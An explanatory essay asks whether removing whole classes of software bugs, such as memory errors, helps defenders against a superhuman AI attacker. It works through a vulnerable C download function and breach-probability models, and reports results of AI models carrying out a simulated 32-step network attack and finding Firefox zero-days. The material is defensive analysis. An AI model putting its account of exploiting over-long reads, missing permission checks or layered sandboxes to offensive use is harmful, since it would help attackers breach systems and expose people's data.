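# Whether eliminating classes of software bugs favours defenders against a superhuman attacker

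## What is a bug class, and what would it mean to shift the balance?

Software security is the work of keeping programs from leaking data, being taken over or breaking down when someone sends them hostile input. Most of that work is finding and fixing flaws one at a time. Another approach is to change the programming language, the hardware or the way engineers check their code so that a whole kind of flaw can no longer occur. The US federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency endorsed this approach for memory errors in CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), which describes languages that prevent such errors as the most comprehensive mitigation.

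AI systems that search for flaws and write attack code are a harder test of this approach. If an attacker outperforms every human team, removing one kind of flaw may still protect the defender, or the attacker may just use another kind. Predicting which will happen requires a few distinctions that people tend to blur in everyday talk about "bugs" and "hacks".

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

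CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy. Coding mistakes cause many vulnerabilities, but so do configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. CERT/CC also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, which is an installed copy of that product. A maker can fix the product in a day while thousands of instances remain vulnerable until their operators apply the fix.

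A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has issued a fix. Nobody can count them all, because some remain undetected. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence group (2026), counts only those that attackers are known to have used before a patch was public. The group tracked 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Memory errors accounted for roughly 35% of the 2025 total.

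A bug class is a set of flaws that share one cause and that one design change can rule out together. The shared remedy matters most here, because many similar flaws have no common fix. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that most security issues found each year are variants of known patterns and that new kinds are rarely discovered.

### One function, two flaws

Consider a service that stores documents for its customers. After a customer logs in, this function, written in the language C, handles downloads:

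```c
void send_file(Connection *c, int user, int file_id, int length) {
    char *data = load_file(file_id);
    send_bytes(c, data, length);
}
```

The function loads a file into memory and sends back `length` bytes. The customer's request supplies both `file_id` and `length`, so both are part of the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can send input to a system or influence it.

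Suppose an attacker opens an ordinary account and uploads a 200-byte file, which the service numbers 1041. The attacker then requests file 1041 with a length of 5,000 bytes. The function does not compare that length with the file's real size. The Rust Book's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* explains that the C language does not define what happens when a program reads past the end of a data structure, and that in practice the program may return whatever is next in memory. The attacker receives the 200 bytes and possibly another 4,800 that belong to something else. MITRE's *CWE-125*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that such bytes can include cryptographic keys. It lists Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in which the OpenSSL encryption library relied on a length that did not match the data, as an example.

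Now suppose the attacker requests file 1042, which belongs to somebody else, and gives its correct length. The function loads the file and sends it without checking that `user` may read it, though every memory access is valid. MITRE's *CWE-862* gives a nearly identical example, a bulletin board that verifies a user's password and then displays any private message whose number the user types in.

Rewriting the function in Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents the over-long read. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. Rust keeps track of each array's length and checks every index against it. In The Rust Book's demonstration, a program asks for the element at index 99 of a three-element list, and Rust halts the program with a message giving the index and the list's length. The programmer no longer has to remember the check, because the language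 supplies it. The attacker may still be able to crash the download service by sending bad lengths, which is a nuisance and sometimes expensive, but the neighbouring memory stays private.

Rewriting the function in Rust would not add the missing permission check, so the function would still return file 1042 without checking permission. MITRE classes the weakness as "Not Language-Specific". One of the real cases it lists is a deployment tool written in Go, which, like Rust, checks array bounds automatically. The tool let users create or update applications without the necessary privileges.

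The two flaws differ in where the broken rule comes from. No program has a good reason to read past the end of its own data, so the designers of a language can forbid it once for every program. Whether customer 7 may read file 1042, however, depends on what the service is for. This second kind of flaw is a logic flaw, a mistake in what the program was written to do that occurs without any memory error. Charrier and colleagues note that software makers have trouble detecting flaws in logic and design because the software is "behaving as designed". Automated tools also have trouble detecting them. MITRE rates automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs as highly effective against out-of-bounds reads, but rates automated analysis of source code as of only limited use against missing permission checks. This is partly because some functions are supposed to be open to everyone and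 a tool cannot determine which.

Design can still prevent some logic flaws. The service's engineers could route all file access through one component that refuses by default, and MITRE recommends frameworks of this type. If an engineer forgot to add a permission rule, the component would deny access. But someone would still have to specify who may read which files, and the component would enforce those rules even if they were wrong.

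### Ways to eliminate a class

Hardening means changing a system so that attacks fail by design, before anyone sees an attack. Three methods can remove a class outright.

The Rust example relies on language rules. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, rejects some dangerous programs and inserts checks into others. However, CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, written with the FBI, points out that developers can switch off the protections of some memory-safe languages, and that safe code in one part of a package does not fix unsafe code in the libraries around it. Flaws that get in these ways are residual flaws, as are the logic flaws that the language doesn't address. There are now several years of evidence on how much memory-safe languages have achieved in practice.

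Runtime or hardware enforcement requires few changes to the source code and blocks invalid memory accesses as they happen. A compiler can add bounds checks to existing C code. A processor can store the permitted range with each memory address and block any access outside it. Such a protection is a hard barrier, which means it makes an attack step impossible as long as its assumptions hold.

Many protections that run alongside old code do less than this. Address space layout randomization (ASLR), for example, shuffles the positions of code and data in memory so that an attacker has to guess where things are. This is friction, meaning that it makes an attack step slower or more laborious but leaves the flaw in place. Technical advisers to CISA (2023) reviewed two decades of this kind of defence and concluded that it had made exploitation harder only temporarily. One reason is that memory addresses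 can leak. The 4,800 stray bytes from the download service may contain some, and an attacker who reads them no longer needs to guess.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the program must and must not do. Of the three, only formal verification can address the permission flaw directly, provided the specification defines who may read which file. Every guarantee also depends on a trusted computing base, the parts (compiler, runtime, hardware, proof checker) that are assumed to be correct. Böhme (2024) cautions in *SoK*, a survey of security guarantees, that even verified software can contain security flaws.

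Patching and monitoring work differently. A patch repairs one flaw in one product after somebody has found it. CSET describes a common mistake in which the developer blocks one exploit but leaves its cause in place, so a slightly different exploit still works. Monitoring means watching a running system for signs of attack and responding to them. It prevents nothing by itself, but it can help protect against flaws nobody has found yet.

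| Approach | Over-long read | Missing permission check | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Ends in this function, may persist in others | Ends in this function, may persist in others | Someone finds the flaw first and operators install the fix |
| Monitoring | An odd length may raise an alarm | The request resembles a normal download | The response comes before the data is gone |
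| Language rules | The program halts | No effect | The compiler is correct and no unsafe code intervenes |
| Runtime or hardware enforcement | The access fails | No effect | The check covers every access |
| Formal verification | Cannot occur in the proved code | Cannot occur if the specification forbids it | The specification and the trusted computing base are right |

### What "the balance" measures

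The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from international relations, where Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to assess how likely conflict is. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists what people have since meant by it in computer security, including money spent, damage done, coercive influence and inconvenience. He doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable.

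For hardening, the most useful of these meanings compares the money, time, skilled labour and computing power an attacker needs to succeed with what a defender needs to prevent it. Absolute figures are poor. Lohn mentions published estimates of the cost of offensive operations that span six orders of magnitude. It is easier to tell which way a change shifts the balance than where the balance stands, and Lohn also treats the shift as the question worth asking.

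An attacker who has several routes into a system, and who knows what each would cost, will take the cheapest. If the routes cost *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ, the attacker's cost is

*A* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ)

and the balance is the ratio *A*/*D*, where *D* is the defender's spending. A higher ratio favours the defender.

In an invented example, turning the download service's over-long read into a useful attack costs $50,000, and abusing its missing permission check costs $500. A rewrite in Rust removes the $50,000 route, but the attacker still pays only $500. The defender has also paid for the rewrite, so the ratio of their costs has shifted in the attacker's favour. If the permission check had already been in place, and the next cheapest route was to bribe an employee for $200,000, the same rewrite would have raised the attacker's cost from $50,000 to $200,000.

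So the number of bugs is a poor measure of the balance between attackers and defenders. A team can remove hundreds of flaws and still leave the attacker's easiest route open, when removing a few others might have closed it. The count can also rise as a target gets harder to attack, because some routes require several flaws in a row and the attacker's effort adds up across the steps. Charrier and colleagues counted 15 zero-days in mobile devices in 2025, up from 9 the year before. Part of that rise reflects harder targets, since they attribute it to attacks that chained three or more vulnerabilities to reach one goal.

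The number of breaches is also misleading, because it depends on how many attackers are trying, what they are after and whether anyone notices. CERT/CC's definition of a security incident includes events that involve no vulnerability, and an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need one. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Google's group tracked in 2025, down markedly from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening is working, but say attackers may also have become better at hiding.

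### Three senses of "superhuman"

A superhuman attacker is an AI system that breaks into systems better than the best human teams, whether through speed, number of parallel attempts, insight, or all three. A system could have one of these abilities without the others, and each defeats a different kind of defence.

An attacker's speed matters wherever the defender relies on a delay. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then exploit that flaw on systems where the patch has not yet been installed. Similarly, a monitoring alarm helps only if somebody acts on it before the attacker has taken the files. Charrier and colleagues expect AI to speed up reconnaissance, the discovery of flaws and the development of exploits. A bounds check that runs on every memory access works the same way however fast the attacker is.

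An attacker that can make many guesses or run many copies of itself can defeat defences that rely on luck or on being overlooked. If a single guess at a randomized address succeeds with probability *p*, then *N* independent guesses succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 1 in 65,536, for example, 65,536 guesses succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Human attackers already automate this kind of guessing, but they cannot assign a skilled analyst to every small company's home-made download service. Many such services are safe today mainly because no one competent has looked at them, and an attacker with enough copies can look at all of them. The bounds check still holds, because it blocks an out-of-bounds access however many times the attacker tries.

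Even a hard barrier may fail against an attacker with superhuman insight. Böhme compares security properties to black swans, because defenders may not know that a property matters until an attacker exploits its absence. He writes that before 2017 no one anticipated the harm that could come from speculative execution, in which processors run instructions ahead of time. A more insightful attacker might find the next such surprise in a compiler or a chip, even when the code that relies on it is faultless. CSET's remark that new bug classes are rare describes what people have found so far, so it is a weak guide to what a better researcher would find.

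The permission flaw in the download service requires none of these abilities. Anyone who can change 1041 to 1042 can use it.

### Three claims to test

The argument that eliminating bug classes helps defenders against a superhuman attacker depends on three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Secure design scales better than monitoring. The designers of a language write a rule once and it applies to every program in that language, while somebody has to watch each running system for as long as it runs. Against this, old code does not rewrite itself, and CISA acknowledges that conversion takes significant effort.

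2. A capable attacker goes round hardened code. In the terms used above, *A* rises only as far as the next cheapest route, which may be a logic flaw, an employee or a supplier. Charrier and colleagues forecast something like this for 2026, with attackers diversifying their techniques and targets as browsers and phones become harder to exploit.

3. AI helps hardening more than it helps attack. Both sides will use it, so the claim concerns who gains more, and whether defenders put their gains into running systems in time. Lohn gathered nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one, considered how AI might alter each, and found the field too varied for a single answer.

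## Why might removing a whole class help more than finding bugs one at a time?

A defender who looks for bugs one at a time has to find the same bugs as the attacker, but in a large program the two will mostly find different ones. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave a numerical example of this in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001).

### Paddy and Brian

Anderson supposes that a product the size of Windows 2000 contains one million bugs, each of which takes an average of one billion hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer that holds a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian works for the army and must find the bugs first. He has the Windows source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation laboratories, which together give him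 10 million hours of testing a year.

If a program has a million bugs and each surfaces on average once in a billion hours, testing will find about one bug every 1,000 hours. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one bug in his first year. Brian, the defender, finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, which would take ten times the hours he gave Brian. Even at 10% a year, Brian has only about a 63% chance of knowing any particular bug after ten years. By then Paddy has ten bugs, and the chance that Brian knows all of them is about 1%.

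A defender who does 10,000 times as much work as an attacker can still lose, because the attacker can use any bug, but the defender has to find the same one the attacker found.

Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers, or a grey market where he can swap information. Second, one fix may remove many bugs at once. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer in its working memory, a new compiler might remove all of those overflows. Third, the makers could shrink the security-critical part of the system until testers can find the bugs in it. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write and platform companies compete for application developers.

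The compiler fix saves Brian, the defender, a great deal of work. To find half of the million bugs by testing, he would need about 690 million hours, or 69 years, and somebody would then have to repair 500,000 separate faults. But the fix only halves the rate at which Paddy, the attacker, finds bugs, from one a year to one every two years, and he can make up the difference with one recruit who has the same amount of free time. Removing a class of bugs can take far less work than searching for them individually and still leave the attacker with plenty to find, if enough other bugs remain.

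### Sparse or dense?

People in computer security have argued for years about how many vulnerabilities remain in software. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) wrote that every fix improves security if vulnerabilities are sparse. If they are plentiful, patching the ones that one country finds hardly slows anybody down, because other countries will mostly find different ones. Geer (2014), in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, similarly wrote that removing one vulnerability from six is a 15% improvement, while removing one from six thousand makes no detectable difference.

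Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, but Geer thought they were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them. However, Geer could not say whether machine-written flaws would strengthen or weaken his conclusion, and his colleagues were already seeing web applications of more than two gigabytes that only a machine could have written.

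Schneier took the pessimistic view of the total, but he still expected a large benefit from tools and coding practices that remove entire classes, because some bugs are easier to find than others and a class that tools can recognise contains many of the easy ones. He also thought that people tend to rediscover each other's bugs. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) report in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the most sophisticated study they knew of supported the opposite claim, that an attacker is unlikely to have found any given bug that a defender finds, though they do not consider it conclusive.

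The strongest version of the "dense" position comes from the theory of computing. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Spring (2023) uses these results in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* to argue that deployed software always contains more vulnerabilities to find. He recommends that defenders concentrate on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand failures.

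The theorems only rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, which leaves room for proofs about particular programs. Language designers also avoid the problem more simply, by having the compiler reject any program it cannot show to be safe. Rust does this, although it means rejecting some harmless programs, and adds runtime checks for cases such as array indexes. Spring's argument is therefore a strong objection to trying to find every bug by searching, but a much weaker one to removing a class of bugs by design.

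Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) takes a middle position that fits the evidence better than either extreme. Bugs in a heavily studied project such as OpenSSL or Chrome are sparse, so fixing them helps, but the world contains an enormous amount of code, and it changes quickly. On this view, the useful question is how many bugs remain at a particular boundary.

Defenders can try to estimate that number. Geer (2015) suggested capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one review team finds 20 flaws, a second finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which makes the total around 60. Together the teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain. But if the teams use similar tools, their lists will overlap more than they would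 by chance, and the estimate will be too low.

A better searcher can also find many bugs in code that seemed to have few left. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted search of Firefox led to 22 security fixes in one release, and that a search with a stronger model led to 271 in a later one. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, nevertheless called the defects "finite", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. He may be right, but a count of 271 is equally consistent with few bugs remaining or many. If later searches with still better models found almost nothing, that would be much better evidence for his claim.

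### The chance that at least one bug gets through

The number of bugs matters only in combination with the attacker's skill. Take a single boundary, such as the one that keeps a web page from reaching the rest of a computer. Suppose it contains *N* exploitable bugs, and the attacker finds each of them with probability *a* before the defender fixes it. If the finds are independent, the attacker fails only by missing every one, so the chance of a breach is

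*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴺ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boundary has 130 bugs, and that rewriting it in another language would remove the 100 that are memory errors. If an attacker finds each bug with probability 0.01, the rewrite lowers the chance of a breach from 73% to 26%. If the probability is 0.2, the rewrite lowers the chance of a breach from almost exactly 100% to 99.9%. The second improvement is far larger in relative terms, because the defender's chance of avoiding a breach grows by a factor of about five billion, but it still reaches only about one in 800.

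The weaker attacker has a 50% chance of a breach when about 69 bugs remain, and the stronger attacker has the same chance when about three remain. The rewrite brings the number of bugs below 69 but leaves it well above three, so only the stronger attacker is still more likely than not to succeed.

Important systems usually have several layers of defence. An attacker who takes over the part of a browser that displays a page may still have to escape from its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs, and then take over the operating system. If an attacker must break three layers, and the chance of breaking each is *P* independently of the others, the chance of a breach is *P*³.

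| Bugs left in each layer | One layer, *a* = 0.01 | One layer, *a* = 0.2 | Three layers, *a* = 0.01 | Three layers, *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | about 100% | 39% | about 100% |
| 30 | 26% | 99.9% | 1.8% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 2% | 36% | under 0.001% | 4.7% |

With 30 bugs in each layer, the extra layers do almost nothing against the stronger attacker. With two bugs in each, they cut the chance of a breach from 36% to about 5%. The attacker has to get through every layer, so the chances of getting through each one multiply, and with 30 bugs in a layer that chance is close to 100%.

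By the same formula, removing bugs from one layer can help far more than removing the same number across all layers. Suppose a defender has 30 bugs in each of three layers and can remove 30 in total. Removing ten from each layer leaves the stronger attacker with a 97% chance of getting through. Removing 29 from a single layer lowers that to 20%, and removing the thirtieth lowers it to zero, because the attacker must get through every layer and that one has nothing left to exploit. Against a strong attacker, eliminating a class of bugs therefore helps most when it leaves close to zero flaws at a boundary the attacker can't avoid. Eliminating a class that makes up three quarters of the bugs at a boundary may be worth little if the remaining quarter is still 30 bugs.

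Louis Nyffenegger (2026), who founded the security-training company PentesterLab, points out that modern exploits are chains, so the attacker needs every link while the defender need break only one. This popular argument for optimism holds for a chain the attacker has already built, but an attacker who loses one link can replace it if the same layer contains 29 other bugs. Breaking links works much better for a defender who keeps returning to one layer until the attacker runs out of replacements, and Nyffenegger does recommend rewriting any pattern that keeps producing flaws.

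### When independence fails

The 5% figure assumes that the layers fail independently. They may not if, for instance, all three use the same library or one technique works on all of them. If anything that breaks the first layer also breaks the other two, the chance of a breach returns to 36%, the same as for a single layer. Thomas Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, expects something close to this from AI agents. He writes that to an agent, a stack of sandboxes, kernels and hypervisors is "an iterated version of the same problem".

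Layers can also fail together without sharing any code, because the same attacker faces all of them. Suppose half of the possible attackers find each bug with probability 0.01 and half with probability 0.39, so the average is still 0.2. With two bugs in each of three layers, the chance of a breach is about 12%, compared with 5% if every attacker had the average probability. Almost all of this risk comes from the skilled half. Multiplying average failure rates therefore understates the risk when the attacker's skill is uncertain.

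Within a single layer, correlation between bugs has the opposite effect and lowers the attacker's chance. If an attacker would find either all of 30 similar bugs or none, they count as one bug, and the stronger attacker's chance is 20%, not the 99.9% the formula gives. Bugs in the same class share a cause, so some correlation is likely, and the example above probably exaggerates the rewrite's benefit. In the extreme case, where the 100 memory errors behave as one bug, removing them lowers the weaker attacker's chance only from about 27% to 26%. The real benefit is somewhere between that and the full drop from 73% to 26%.

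Defenders benefit when they find the same bugs as the attacker, because they can fix a bug before the attacker uses it. There are early signs that this overlap is growing. In a comment on Ptacek's article at the Linux news site LWN, Willy Tarreau, who handles reports to the Linux kernel's security list, said that duplicate reports had begun to arrive every day from different people who had found the same bug using AI tools, which had never happened before.

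### What happens when both sides search harder

Anderson gave his two men fixed amounts of time. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides increase their effort together, as they would if better tools for finding bugs became available to everyone. They count a zero-day as any bug that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Let *x* be the attacker's effort and *y* the defender's, measured so that one unit finds one bug on average. The expected number of zero-days is then

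*S* = min(*N*, *x*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *y*)) / *N*

The attacker's expected number of zero-days is the number of bugs the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all bugs that the defender has missed. If there are ten bugs and the attacker and defender each spend one unit of effort, the expected number is 0.9. It rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten.

At first, extra searching helps the attacker, because the two sides find different bugs. Later it helps the defender, because few bugs remain that only one side knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare it to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around half a wall, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. Anderson's example belongs at the start of this pattern, where Brian has found about 1% of the bugs.

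They list four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop an attack there.
- The defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough.
- At some lower level of spending, there must be gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any one point, and fail if it fails at all of them.

The first condition is weaker in practice than in the formula, because users take time to install patches. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, accepts that AI bug-finding favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

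The second condition is the most doubtful. The formula assumes that nobody adds new bugs and that searchers find bugs at a steady rate until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defenders have a decisive advantage only if they can find large majorities of their vulnerabilities faster than developers introduce new ones. Even finding a large majority may not be enough, because an attacker may need only one. If both sides independently find 95% of 130 bugs, the attacker still has about six that the defender missed.

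Eliminating a class reduces *N*, and how much that helps depends on whether the remaining bugs become harder to find. Suppose each side has 30 units of effort and the defender removes 100 of the 130 bugs by changing the language. If a unit of effort still finds one bug, the defender can now find all 30 that remain, and the expected number of zero-days falls from 23 to zero. If bugs become harder to find as they thin out, as in Anderson's example, each side still finds only 23% of them, and the expected number of zero-days falls from 23 to about five. The defender gains in both cases, but eliminating the class brings forward the point at which more searching favours defence only in the first.

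Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated bug-finding was ambiguous. Better tools increase searching, which may help attackers first, but they may also lead both sides to the same bugs, which helps defenders.

### Is security now "proof of work"?

Attackers and defenders can both now pay for AI systems to search for bugs. Companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text that the system reads or writes. Breunig (2026) concludes in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that a defender must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them. The term "proof of work" comes from cryptocurrencies, where computers compete to find an input that makes a scrambling function produce a particular kind of output. Every guess is equally likely to succeed, so whoever can afford the most guesses usually wins.

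Breunig's evidence is a test that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2026. Several AI models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost $12,500 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and no other model completed it. The institute saw no sign of diminishing returns within the token budgets it tested.

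Breunig therefore expects software teams to add a hardening phase, in which AI agents look for exploits until the money runs out. He also expects widely used open-source libraries to become more valuable, because many companies can help search them for exploits. He admits that attackers will spend more on those libraries too.

Antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, replied that proof of work is the wrong analogy. Enough guesses will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a program has a limited number of meaningfully different paths, and repeated runs of an AI model eventually cover the ones the model can follow. After that, more runs add nothing because the limit is the model's intelligence.

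The example antirez gives is a bug in the OpenBSD operating system's handling of SACK, a feature that lets a computer report which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The bug appears only when three facts combine: the code fails to check the start of a range, a number can overflow, and the program can then enter a branch written on the assumption that a certain pointer is never empty. According to antirez, weak models sometimes report one of the first two facts because it resembles a familiar kind of bug, but they never identify how the facts combine. He says somewhat stronger models are even less likely to report a bug, because they make fewer false guesses and still miss the real problem. He tested only this bug, informally, and gives no counts, so others would have to repeat the test across many bugs before it could support a general rule.

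Breunig's evidence fits antirez's explanation fairly well. The models had the same budget for each attempt and only one finished, so the difference came from the model rather than the spending. The lack of diminishing returns supports Breunig, but only up to 100 million tokens, and returns could level off beyond that. The test also measured how well a model can carry an attack through a simulated network. Finding an unknown flaw in code that experts have studied for years is a different task, and extra spending may affect it differently.

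Breunig's rule, which is based on who spends more, also fails to account for how common bugs are. In Anderson's example, Brian puts in 10,000 times as much effort as Paddy but has only a 1% chance of knowing Paddy's bug, so outspending the attacker is nowhere near enough when bugs are dense. If they are sparse and a model can find them all, the defender needs to spend only enough to finish the search, however much the attacker spends.

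The two views also lead to different predictions about an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose the attacker with *a* = 0.2 gets a fresh, independent chance every month and the defender fixes nothing. After a year, the attacker has a 93% chance of having found any given bug, and a nearly 99% chance of having broken through the three layers with two bugs each, which held 95% of the time in the first month. On Breunig's view, then, having few bugs only delays a breach. If antirez is right, later attempts mostly repeat earlier ones, and a bug beyond the model's ability stays hidden until a better model arrives. A defender with access to the same model can find and fix what the attacker would find, but not if the defender gets the better model six months late. This is why antirez expects better models, and faster access to them, to decide the contest.

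Nyffenegger thinks defenders will usually have that access, because firms that sell exploits work in secrecy and often cannot send code to an outside AI company. This reasoning may hold for exploit sellers, but it does not apply to an attacker that is itself the best model available.

If the defender has eliminated a class of bugs and the trusted computing base is sound, *a* is zero for that class, however much the attacker spends and whichever model it uses. The defender can also stop paying to search for that class in every new release and spend the money on the remaining flaws, where both Breunig's budget and antirez's better model still matter.

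## Does secure design scale better than monitoring?

Once a defender has eliminated a class of bugs, nobody has to watch for attacks that use them. That may be the biggest advantage of secure design over monitoring, because watching costs money every day and works only if somebody reacts in time.

Take the download service again, with an attacker who asks for 5,000 bytes of a 200-byte file. If the program checks bounds, it compares two numbers and stops. If the defender relies on monitoring, a sensor has to record the request, a detector has to recognise it as hostile, and a person or program has to choose a response and carry it out. The defence works only if

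*t*(recognise) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(attack)

This attack ends when the reply leaves the server, perhaps a few milliseconds after the request arrives. Monitoring would have to act within that time to stop the 4,800 stray bytes from leaking, although a slower response might still stop whatever the attacker does with them next. The bounds check doesn't depend on a fast response, and it needs no more staff for a million attackers than for one.

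### Who pays, and how often

A rewrite costs the same however many people install the program, whereas the cost of monitoring grows with the number of machines and years. Suppose a rewrite costs $20 million and monitoring costs $50 per machine per year (both figures are invented). For a program on a million machines, monitoring costs $50 million every year, which is 2.5 times the one-time cost of the rewrite. For a home-made service on a single server, even a $200,000 rewrite would cost as much as 4,000 years of monitoring.

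The comparison makes the rewrite look better than it should, because the $50 pays for alarms covering every program on the machine, and most owners would keep paying it after the rewrite. But it suggests that secure design scales well in languages, operating systems, browsers and common libraries. It scales much less well in code that only one organisation runs.

### Why no detector can be perfect

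Monitoring also has a theoretical limit. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) showed that no program can examine every other program and always tell correctly whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. He imagined a program that runs a virus detector, *D*, on itself and infects other programs only if *D* reports that it is not a virus. Whichever answer *D* gives is therefore wrong.

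Watching what programs do, rather than how they look, doesn't avoid the problem. Cohen pointed out that a virus uses the same system services as other programs, which also have legitimate uses. Even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review later proofs of the same kind, including one about malicious behaviour that begins only after a trigger.

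These results rule out a perfect detector, but a useful one is still possible. Cohen wrote that a detector can be built to catch any particular virus, although some virus can always be written to get past it. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for what works well in practice.

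Language designers face the same kind of impossibility, but a compiler's mistakes are less disruptive than a monitor's. When a compiler rejects a harmless program, a programmer rewrites a few lines, with no attack under way. A monitor that mistakes a harmless event for an attack interrupts a customer or takes up an analyst's time, and may do so repeatedly. A compiler can therefore reject everything doubtful, but a monitor that did this would stop the business it protects.

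### Ten attacks in a million events

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alarm every ten days and leave the thousand daily false alarms unchanged. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

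People tend to overlook how rare attacks are when they judge a detector, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a network of a few dozen users. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 events, about two thirds of alarms would be real, but at 100 false alarms a day, only 2% would be.

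Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he turned to research on people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. That research indicated that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He then compared his target false alarm rate of one in 100,000 with published tests. Some detectors that look for known attacks came close to the target. Detectors that flag anything unusual, which are meant to catch new attacks, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. He also warned that proving detectors can't meet the target would take as much work as proving they can.

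His test results are more than 25 years old, but the arithmetic still applies. If an attacker runs many copies and 10,000 of the million events are malicious, the same detector raises 9,900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so nine in ten alarms are real. The staff would then believe the alarms, but they would have nearly 11,000 to deal with each day, and another 100 attacks would raise no alarm.

### How fast intruders move

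Several security companies publish yearly figures from the break-ins they investigate. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) measures how long criminals take to get from the first machine they enter to a second one. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents and measures how long intruders take to get stolen data out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and the security firm Sophos (2026) reports on its own investigations from the same year. Both reports give the dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside before being detected.

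| Time since the intruder got in | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Until one group hands its access to another (median) | 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| Until criminals reach a second machine (average) | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Until data leaves, in the fastest cases | 72 minutes | Palo Alto Networks |
| Until the intruder reaches the server that manages user accounts | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Until detection (median) | 3 days | Sophos |
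| Until detection (median) | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Until detection, espionage cases (median) | 122 days | Kutscher |

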